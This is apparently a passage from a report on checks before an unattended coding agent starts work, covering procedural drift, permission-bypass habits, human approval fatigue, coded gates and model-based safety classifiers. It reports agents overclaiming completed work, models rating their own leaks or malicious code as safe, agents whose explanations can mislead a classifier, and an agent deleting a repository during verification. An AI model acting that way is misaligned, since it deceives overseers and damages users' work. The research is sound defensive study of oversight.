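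A company with 40 such engineers runs 10,000 sessions a year and should expect about one accident. If one happens, the other 39 engineers can still truthfully say that skipping the check has never caused an accident in their own work.

By skipping the check, the engineer also loses a better source of evidence. With an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-stop rate, the check would catch about two real hazards a year and cause about 12 false stops. The engineer who skips it sees neither, and most of the hazards leave no trace.

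The Bedford crew's record was just as uninformative. The recorders show the elevator moving freely during all 175 earlier takeoffs, so the lock had been off each time. But 175 takeoffs are too few to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the crew would leave the lock on once in 60 flights on average.

### Normalization of deviance

People often call this kind of slide "normalization of deviance", a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, and the pilots' site Code7700 applies it to the Bedford crew. Vaughan developed the idea to explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger with seven people aboard. In the archives, she found an organisation that consistently followed its own decision procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken safety rules.

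The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to them in flight. When they found some in 1981, they fixed what they thought was the cause and judged the damage acceptable. The next flight had none, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, partly because tests indicated that a second ring would hold if the first failed.

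Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, says the engineers "normalized" the damage, meaning they examined evidence that a booster was not performing as predicted and reinterpreted it as acceptable. They did this openly in official analyses, and a four-level review passed the results upward. The review was meant to be adversarial, but each level depended on evidence from the same group of engineers.

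By the eve of the launch, it was hard to change the belief that the booster was safe. Engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which also had the worst damage. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted their proposed limit. NASA managers challenged the analysis, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

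In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing Challenger with the later loss of the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan describes how such a slide starts. A first decision succeeds, or doesn't obviously fail, and becomes the precedent for the next. This part of the theory fits Bedford well, but her account of NASA's rule-following doesn't, because the pilots dropped a required check and, as far as anyone knows, never analysed the risk. "Procedural drift" is the more exact term for what they did.

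Forgetting a check is a different problem from choosing to skip it, although both can leave the same gap in the record. The NTSB's *Flight Control Locks* (2015), a safety alert about four accidents in two years, links omissions to interruptions, distractions and time pressure as well as to complacency. The crew at Bedford probably forgot the lock, since they had released it before every other recorded takeoff, but they had also stopped doing the check that would have caught the mistake. A reminder may be enough for an engineer who was interrupted by a phone call before testing the backup, but it will do much less for one who remembers the test and considers it pointless.

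Vaughan also describes organisations that forget after an accident, as attention fades and daily work brings back old routines. The temporary fall in missed control checks after Bedford may be an example.

Some departures from a rule are justified. Vaughan contrasts NASA with US air traffic control, where the airspace differs so much from place to place that standard rules and equipment don't suit every facility. When controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, began sharing a new control room in 2004, its ring of desks had too few openings for supervisors to reach the radar screens quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers from both places had the ring split into two smaller ones with four openings each, and changed how the two teams divided the airspace.

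The controllers had a specific reason for the change, and people with different interests argued over it. NASA's engineers also had reasons and held meetings, so a written justification isn't enough to distinguish adaptation from drift. It helps to ask whether there is a reason for departing from the procedure other than the lack of accidents. An engineer who skips the backup test because the agent is working on a disposable copy has such a reason, but one who says that the backups have always been fine is relying only on the lack of accidents.

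### Bypass mode in coding agents

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve every file change and shell command. Users could write standing rules that allowed certain commands, click "don't ask again", or turn on a bypass mode that removes the prompts. A user who starts in bypass mode approves every action before anyone has seen what the agent will do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common these choices were in June 2026.

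| Measure | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | How much each rule allows |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Which of the two they did, and whether they did it once or daily |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% | How many users account for them, and what the agent could reach |

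A rule that lets an agent run the test suite is a sensible decision made in advance, but many rules are much broader. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

The published figures on bypass mode don't separate isolated environments from live ones. Skipping the prompts is reasonable in a disposable container with no credentials or network access, where the worst outcome may be having to rebuild the container. On a laptop with a token like the one at PocketOS, the same setting could lead to a company losing its database. If most of the 25% were in isolated containers, the figure would be no cause for concern.

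They are also weak evidence of drift. Anthropic gives a trend only for standing rules, which were spreading by about five percentage points every five weeks. But a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it, so the share can rise even if users write new rules no faster than before. To find drift, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and check whether they start bypassing prompts in riskier places.

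Anthropic published the figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which became the default on several plans in August 2026. That purpose is a reason to read its interpretation with some care, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

### When the check is at fault

People who bypass a check may have good reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away if they have to answer prompts at every step. Isolating the agent's tools in a sandbox was safer than bypassing the prompts, but users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. Bypass mode was the easiest way to let the agent work overnight. Gusto, a company using Claude Code, found that fatigue with the prompts was pushing its engineers towards turning them off entirely.

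Users also have reason to ignore a check that is often wrong or irrelevant. In the earlier example, six in seven stops were false, and overriding them was sensible for some hazards. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users will refuse when a question gives them something to decide, though it doesn't prove that they examine plans more carefully, since many of the permission requests are probably harmless.

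Experienced users may also be replacing one kind of supervision with another. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That could work well while they are at the desk, but it offers no protection after they go home.

People sometimes skip a check because of a trivial obstacle. In August 2013 a pilot crashed a small Cessna with a pin still locking the control column. He had gone through the pre-takeoff checklist but left out the control check because he was afraid of knocking his tablet off its mount on the column. More instruction on discipline might have helped him, but so would mounting the tablet elsewhere.

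However, bad design can't excuse every bypass. The check at Bedford required a few movements of the column and pedals and would have given a clear result, but the crew had stopped doing it. People can also stop doing a fast, accurate check if it almost never finds a problem, and the engineer who runs one on the overnight agent may go months without seeing it fail.

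## When a person approves the start, do they examine it?

A company can keep the overnight agent idle until an engineer clicks "approve", but the engineer can still click without looking. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often do, even when the danger is clearly visible.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

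Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the hazardous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The danger seems to have been recognisable, because an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Even the 5% may overstate how much the testers noticed by then. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all permission requests, most of which are probably harmless. The people and settings differ, but the comparison suggests that a plainly dangerous command late in a session was hardly more likely to be refused than a routine one.

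The study's main limitation is that the testers worked in an environment built for it instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The decline during sessions is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

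Developers report similar habits. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among the others, 67% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully before approving them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a long run of approvals may reflect only habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, so it doesn't show that people have come to trust the agent.

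### Do people examine plans more carefully?

Some coding agents can write a plan before they change anything that lists the files they will edit and how. In the Anthropic figures cited earlier, users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single permission requests. At a readiness gate, a person also gives approval once, before the work begins. If people examine plans properly, approval at the start could work much better than the 13.6% suggests.

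There are good reasons to expect people to examine a plan more carefully than a permission prompt. A plan arrives when the user has just been thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts something else. The plan is mostly in ordinary language, and it is easy to change because the agent hasn't done any work yet. The user can also spend longer on one plan than on each of fifty commands.

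But people can reject a plan because they dislike the approach. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% mentioned a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The developers were describing work already under way, but if they judge plans the same way, many of the rejections are unrelated to hazards.

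Interviews also suggest that many people read plans superficially. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some read lightly because they could undo the work or planned to inspect the code later, a sensible reason that doesn't apply when an agent can delete a database overnight.

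Even a careful reader may be unable to find the fault in a plan. One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was recorded only deep in another team's wiki. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using AI agents for everyday tasks, notes that users may easily overlook plan steps that are convincing but wrong.

The 39% also doesn't apply to every product. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a system in which engineers must approve a plan before the agent writes code. The engineers approved 82% of its plans, so they turned down at most 18%.

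A high rejection rate can make a review look more protective than it is. If users rejected 39% of plans regardless of content, they would reject 39% of hazardous plans without noticing any of the hazards. That is nearly three times the testers' catch rate. The users would then ask for a different approach, and the revised plan could contain the same hazard.

An experiment could settle which reading is right. Developers would work on their own projects, and the experimenters would insert a harmless imitation of a hazard, such as a step that appears to run on the production database. The hazard would appear in the plan for a random half of the developers, and in a single permission prompt during the work for the rest. A rejection would count as a catch only if the developer named the hazard or had the agent remove it. The experimenters would also record how often developers stopped safe work,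 since someone who rejects everything stops every hazard too.

Such a study needn't be large. If people catch 13.6% of hazards in single prompts and twice that share in plans, the sample-size formula used earlier for surgical trials gives about 134 developers per group.

The experiment should also compare new users with people who have approved many plans. An engineer who approves one overnight run each working day will have approved 50 within ten weeks. If attention recovers between days, the engineer may still read the fiftieth plan as carefully as the first. Otherwise, asking only once per session just delays the decline that Anthropic observed within sessions.

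### When every check has passed

The engineer approving the overnight run will usually see that all six checks have passed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people in a similar position, although they were judging finished code. Each of 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the visible checks, and in two it passed them but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

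Participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect unresolved, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had made some effort to check the code. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
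| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants found and fixed the other two defects in other ways, one of them by reading the code.)

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Many participants never ran a test that could have failed. One said of the test cases and the required check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

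Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Spending longer may have helped, but part of the difference could be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

A visible failure may make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Some defects were much harder to find than others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. However, those 11 tasks involved only six people. Participants as a whole also caught about the same share of hidden defects before they had seen a failure (39%) as afterwards (40%), so the evidence that failures briefly make people more careful is weak.

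A green result can take the place of scrutiny. On the overnight run, an engineer who sees only "backup: passed" has little reason to ask whether anyone has tested a restore. Adding human approval to the six checks may therefore help very little, because the engineer may rely on the same results they are supposed to question.

### Rare hazards are easier to miss

Even people who are looking for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects. Later experiments often use a letter T among Ls. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with no other change to the task, can raise the share that people miss from 10% to between 30% and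 40%.

People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from other objects, or because they become more reluctant to report one. Psychologists separate these possibilities with two measures, which can be written with the catch rate *c* and the false-stop rate *f*:

sensitivity = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is higher when someone flags many targets and few harmless cases, and the criterion is higher when they flag fewer cases of either kind.

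Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. An engineer who checks each morning how the run went gets this kind of feedback, and nearly all of it confirms that approving was correct.

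The effect extends beyond volunteers looking at letters. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 breast scans, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the scans they read in that period had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

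| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Criterion, from the formula above | 0.16 | −0.28 |

In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work. The settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but if anything, one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

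Extremely rare targets may be even harder to catch. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to recognise. When a person approves a start, how often each kind of hazard occurs may therefore matter as much as how often any hazard occurs. If 1% of sessions have some hazard, a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file might be present in only one session in 1,000.

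Researchers still disagree about what causes the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and regularly asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If that explanation is right, shorter review sessions might help more than reminders that hazards exist. However, this was one online study in which each person did more than 1,400 searches, and an engineer who approves one run a night has much less time to become bored.

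The low-prevalence effect probably explains only part of Anthropic's result. Its testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, far more than people miss in most search experiments. A simpler explanation is that they weren't searching, since nobody had told them to look for danger and they had other work to do.

### What an approval needs

Asking people to approve fewer actions should help, given how much worse Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, but it isn't enough on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight of the necessary actions through and people decided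 on the other ten, but they blocked only 53.9% of the seven.

Even when people had only ten requests to review and seven were out of bounds, they approved nearly half of those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight does little harm. Others let the agent read private messages or permanently delete a file. The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because deciding on requests was their only job.

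People also need to see what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such evidence helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send a file. The recipient is approved and the filename looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompt designs.

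| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

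Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts and may have had no effect, because the interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Only 20 people used each design, and the researchers treat the results as exploratory. Half of all requests were unsafe, and even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of those. They would probably miss more in real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

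The wording of the question may matter too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the object that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether the target was there, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It returned in a later experiment when people also had to decide whether the object they had picked was the target. A specific question can make people look in the right place, but they may still make the wrong decision about what they find there.

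For the overnight run, "Which of these credentials can delete production data?" is a better question than "Start the agent?", because the engineer can't answer it without looking at the list. This recommendation extrapolates from results with letters on a screen, and the question may fail if the answer is "none" every night and the engineer learns to type that without looking. Felder and colleagues have more direct evidence that structure changes how people review. They gave 16 developers plans that listed the agent's assumptions and let the developers challenge each one. The developers commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, and felt more in control. They also took longer, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more hazards.

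The slower decisions in Hossain and colleagues' study suggest that examining evidence takes time. But Becker and colleagues note that a forced delay before people responded did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. A countdown on the approve button would probably have the same weakness, because the engineer can look at a phone until it ends.

At 11 p.m., an engineer who wants to go home has little time for any of this. It would be better to review the credentials and the latest test restore in the afternoon, and have a script confirm just before the start that neither has changed. If either has, the agent should stay idle until the engineer has looked at the change.

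## Can software, or the agent itself, do the checking?

A company can have fixed code, a separate AI model, or the agent itself do the last check before work starts, as well as parts of the engineer's earlier review.

### What fixed code can settle

Fixed code applies a rule that someone wrote in advance and gives the same answer for the same facts. It costs almost nothing to run, and its fiftieth check is as thorough as its first. For the overnight run, it can check part of every condition but rarely all of it.

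| Condition | What code can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right branch | The current branch matches the name in the job's settings | Whether the engineer entered the right name |
| No uncommitted work | Version control lists no unrecorded edits | Whether a colleague is about to edit the same files |
| Tests pass | Every test in the suite passes | Whether the tests would reveal the faults that matter |
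| Build tool present | The tool runs and builds a small program | Almost nothing |
| Credentials | Which known credentials are within reach and what each permits | Whether the task needs them |
| Backup | A test restore succeeds, and the agent's credentials can't delete the copy | Whether the restored data would be enough to resume business |

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *StateGate*, offer a way to decide which written instructions code can take over. An instruction has to meet four conditions:

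- A program can compute whether the agent has satisfied it.
- Satisfying it leaves evidence that a program can read.
- It matters beyond a single stage of the work, so a program can check it at the boundary between stages.
- The coded check carries the instruction's whole meaning, so deleting the sentence would lose nothing.

"Start only if a test restore has succeeded in the past day" meets all four conditions. "Use only the credentials the task needs" fails because no simple rule can determine what a task needs. A program can compare the credentials it finds with a list of permitted ones, but the engineer has to make the difficult judgement of what belongs on that list.

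*Think Before You Act* (2026) compares code and a model as checkers on the same 50 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. An agent running on GPT-4.1 handled the tasks, and a gate examined each booking, cancellation or other change before it took effect. Code worked out facts such as dates and amounts from the airline's records, and a separate model answered yes-or-no questions about the conversation.

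| What the gate used | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| No real check, but every change sent back once | 50% |
| The model's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and the model's questions | 72% |

Each figure comes from a single trial. Using code alone added about nine solved tasks compared with no gate. Adding the model to the code gained about two more, which could easily be chance. Sending every change back didn't help here, so the benefit probably didn't come just from giving the agent a second chance. But with a different agent model, a second chance alone helped as much as the full gate.

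The airline gate's questions also covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request, so 42 of 101 wrong actions in a separate sample broke none of the rules they checked. Similarly, an agent can pass all six checks for the overnight run when it is about to replace the wrong library.

### Why a checker should not rely on the agent's report

If the harness asks the agent whether the backup works and records its "yes", the agent may have answered without testing the backup, just as an engineer may tick a box without doing the check.

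StateGate avoids this by keeping two records. The agent writes its own account of what it has done, but only a controlling program can write the official record of progress. A validator decides whether a stage is complete by examining the files on disk, and it ignores the agent's account. If something is missing, the agent gets a list of what is missing and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the program forces a stop.

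Huang and colleagues tested this on a security audit with a hidden flaw in a login system. An agent could find the flaw only by working through every stage. In one comparison system, a program controlled movement between stages but accepted the agent's own account of the work within each stage. That agent converted 25,232 files into readable source code but analysed only 19 of them. With StateGate, the agent converted 178 files, analysed all of them and found the flaw, which the three other systems missed.

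This was only one task, so it shows how the mechanism works but is weak evidence of how much it helps. It also shows that reading the disk isn't enough, because the 25,232 files existed and a check that only counted them would have passed. A useful check needs evidence that the required work was done, which here was analysis, not conversion. Even then, an agent can open every file and misunderstand it, and the researchers acknowledge that StateGate doesn't improve an agent's reasoning.

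They also offer a proof that coded checks stay reliable however long the agent's instructions become. If each of *m* checks fails with probability δ, the chance that all of them work is

(1 − δ)<sup>*m*</sup>

The result of this formula doesn't depend on the length of the instructions, which is an advantage over asking a model to remember them. But the result is 100% only if δ is zero. With 20 checks that each fail 1% of the time, the result is about 82%.

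The credentials check should likewise use the hosting provider's list of tokens, not the agent's. At PocketOS, even an honest agent could not have reported the dangerous token at the start, because the agent hadn't found it yet.

### When the tests come from an earlier agent

A test suite may not be independent evidence, because an agent may have written some of the tests. This matters if the overnight agent starts from code that another agent finished the night before.

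In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when nobody checks the earlier work. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request went to an agent in a fresh conversation, along with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agents never learned the results.

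On average, the ten models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Much of that drop is simple arithmetic. An agent that succeeds at each request 95% of the time, independently, will succeed at all 20 in only

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%

of chains. The agents got through 39% of chains without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. The overall figure is 51% because they had repaired some faults by the end.

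There is better evidence that unnoticed failures cause further failures. Requests that followed an unnoticed failure failed about twice as often as requests on sound code. Some of those requests were harder, so the researchers also tried the same requests on the original developers' code, where the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. When an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, later requests succeeded almost as often as they did on human code, so agent-written code was not in itself the problem.

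The agents typically declared a request complete once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. A readiness gate that runs only such tests would approve a broken starting point. The gate needs some tests that the agent didn't write and can't change, or someone has to try the new feature before the next session starts.

That person doesn't have to diagnose the fault. When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair attempt, chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, it handled later requests about as well as it did on sound code. With repairs allowed, though, the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Occasional false alarms did little damage. In a test with two models, the code still passed after about 98% of the repair attempts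 that false alarms prompted.

The projects were mostly small, and hidden tests can't show whether the code does what a user wants. Still, the result is a good reason for the engineer to try the program at 8 a.m. before scheduling another night of work that builds on it.

### What a separate model can add

Code can list a credential's permissions, but the list doesn't show whether the task needs them. A model can try to judge that by reading the list alongside the request and the project's documentation, but it is unclear how far to trust its answer.

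*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways to organise checking. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects). The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points. Each range covers several designs.

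| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, following instructions given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| The agent, after reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent, when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate model, before the harness accepts the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Telling agents at the start to check their work changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +3.9 points, while review by a separate model added 3.9 to 9.5 points. The reviewer was a fairly cheap model that began in a fresh conversation. It could run its own tests but wasn't allowed to change the work. Review and the revisions that followed raised costs by at most 25%, while some designs that made the agent recheck its own finished work raised them by more than 70%.

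A second viewpoint can catch errors that an agent's own tests miss. In one example, an agent had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. A reviewer then tried a line in which the date came before the address, and the pattern missed it. The agent corrected the pattern.

The study measures task success but not harm, so an agent that exposed a password while solving a task would still get full marks if the benchmark's tests passed. The reviewer also examined finished work, so the results are only indirect evidence about checks made before work starts.

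Cuadron and Gupta are much more pessimistic about model reviewers. They gave ten models finished code, half of it wrong, and asked them to accept or reject each piece. The models were right 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, rejected 23% of the wrong code and 8% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of the wrong code but also 58% of the correct code, so its verdicts provide almost no information about whether code is correct.

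These results are compatible because the two studies used the reviewer differently. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer sent its findings to the agent, which could test each one and ignore those that were wrong. Cuadron and Gupta counted only the reviewer's verdict, and every piece of wrong code contained a mistake that its author had already missed. A readiness gate also depends on a verdict, so a bare "ready" or "not ready" from a model deserves little trust. It would be safer to require the model to provide something that code or a person can confirm, such as the name of a token and the permission that makes it dangerous.

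### Consent, and why the checker doesn't see the agent's reasons

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier examines actions that could do damage and blocks those that go beyond what the user authorised. According to error rates Anthropic published in spring 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

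The 17% is nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect. The implied catch rate of 83% is close to the 89% that an automated check achieved in the tester experiment.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action and blocks it if in doubt, which wrongly stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. The model then reasons carefully about only the actions the filter flagged, so it can't catch what the filter missed. This second stage cuts false stops to 0.4%, but it also releases some actions that the filter had rightly blocked, which raises misses to 17%.

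A false stop does little harm here because the agent learns why the classifier refused and can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the run if the agent is unattended. A wrong verdict at the start of the overnight run would do more harm because the engineer wouldn't learn of it until morning.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes). The agent then force-pushes, which can overwrite the shared history, though the user said nothing about doing that. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every solution it found outweighed the benefits.

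A readiness gate has an advantage in such cases because the user is still there to answer questions. If the overnight task is to "remove everything related to the old library", the model can ask beforehand whether that includes settings that other teams' programs still read. If the question first comes up during the night, the model can only guess from the instruction.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue that the user had implicitly approved an action, or that it was deleting only its own files, and the classifier might allow the action as a result. An agent that has mistakenly concluded that a deletion is safe can mislead the classifier without intending to, because it will give a convincing reason for the deletion.

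The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, mainly because a web page or file could contain planted instructions. Including these results and the agent's explanations made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the actions, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

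When results are hidden from the classifier, it can't tell whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it. Even with those results hidden, a start checker can follow StateGate's rule that a checker should read the state of the world, because it can inspect the world itself. It can get the request from the engineer and the permissions from the hosting provider, without relying on the agent's account of either.

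Hiding the agent's work doesn't always help a reviewer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, reviewers who saw the full record of the agent's work produced larger gains on Terminal-Bench than those who saw only its changes. The full record made no clear difference on SWE-bench Verified and led to worse results on a set of visual tasks. A record may help a reviewer decide where to look, and a misleading explanation does less damage when the reviewer is only suggesting corrections. The case for leaving out the agent's arguments is much stronger when the reviewer's approval allows a deletion to go ahead.

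### The agent as its own checker

The agent has to plan the work, so it may notice that something is missing before anyone else does. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by removing tools that every successful run of a task had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human checks of a sample found that about 94% were impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting it.

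The models wrongly went ahead in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. The two models with the lowest rates also had the lowest success rates on the original, feasible tasks, so they may partly just be more likely to stop on any task. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%.

A script could find a missing tool without error if it were given a list of the tools the task required. So the agent can list what it expects to need, and code can check whether each item is there. The list may be incomplete, but the agent no longer decides whether its own requirements have been met.

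There is also direct evidence that models judge their own actions too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions and code. Models rated work more favourably when the conversation showed they had just done it than when the same work appeared in a fresh conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed planted malicious instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

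More time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the cause seems to be the structure of the conversation. A company that tests a checker only on prepared examples may overestimate how well the checker will judge its own work. For the overnight run, the conversation in which the agent planned the work is a poor place to ask whether the plan is safe.

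A fresh conversation with the same model may not be enough. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, nobody told the reviewers who had written the code, yet the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. The reviewer may share the blind spot that caused the mistake, so a different model is usually a better reviewer.

Checking can also do damage. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to set up a code repository that automatically published each branch to a web address. Without special instructions, the agent tested the addresses and passed the final test. In another run, Zhang and colleagues told the same model at the start to verify its work. It also tested the addresses, but then deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed the script that published the branches. The agent rebuilt the repository,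 but it failed the final test.

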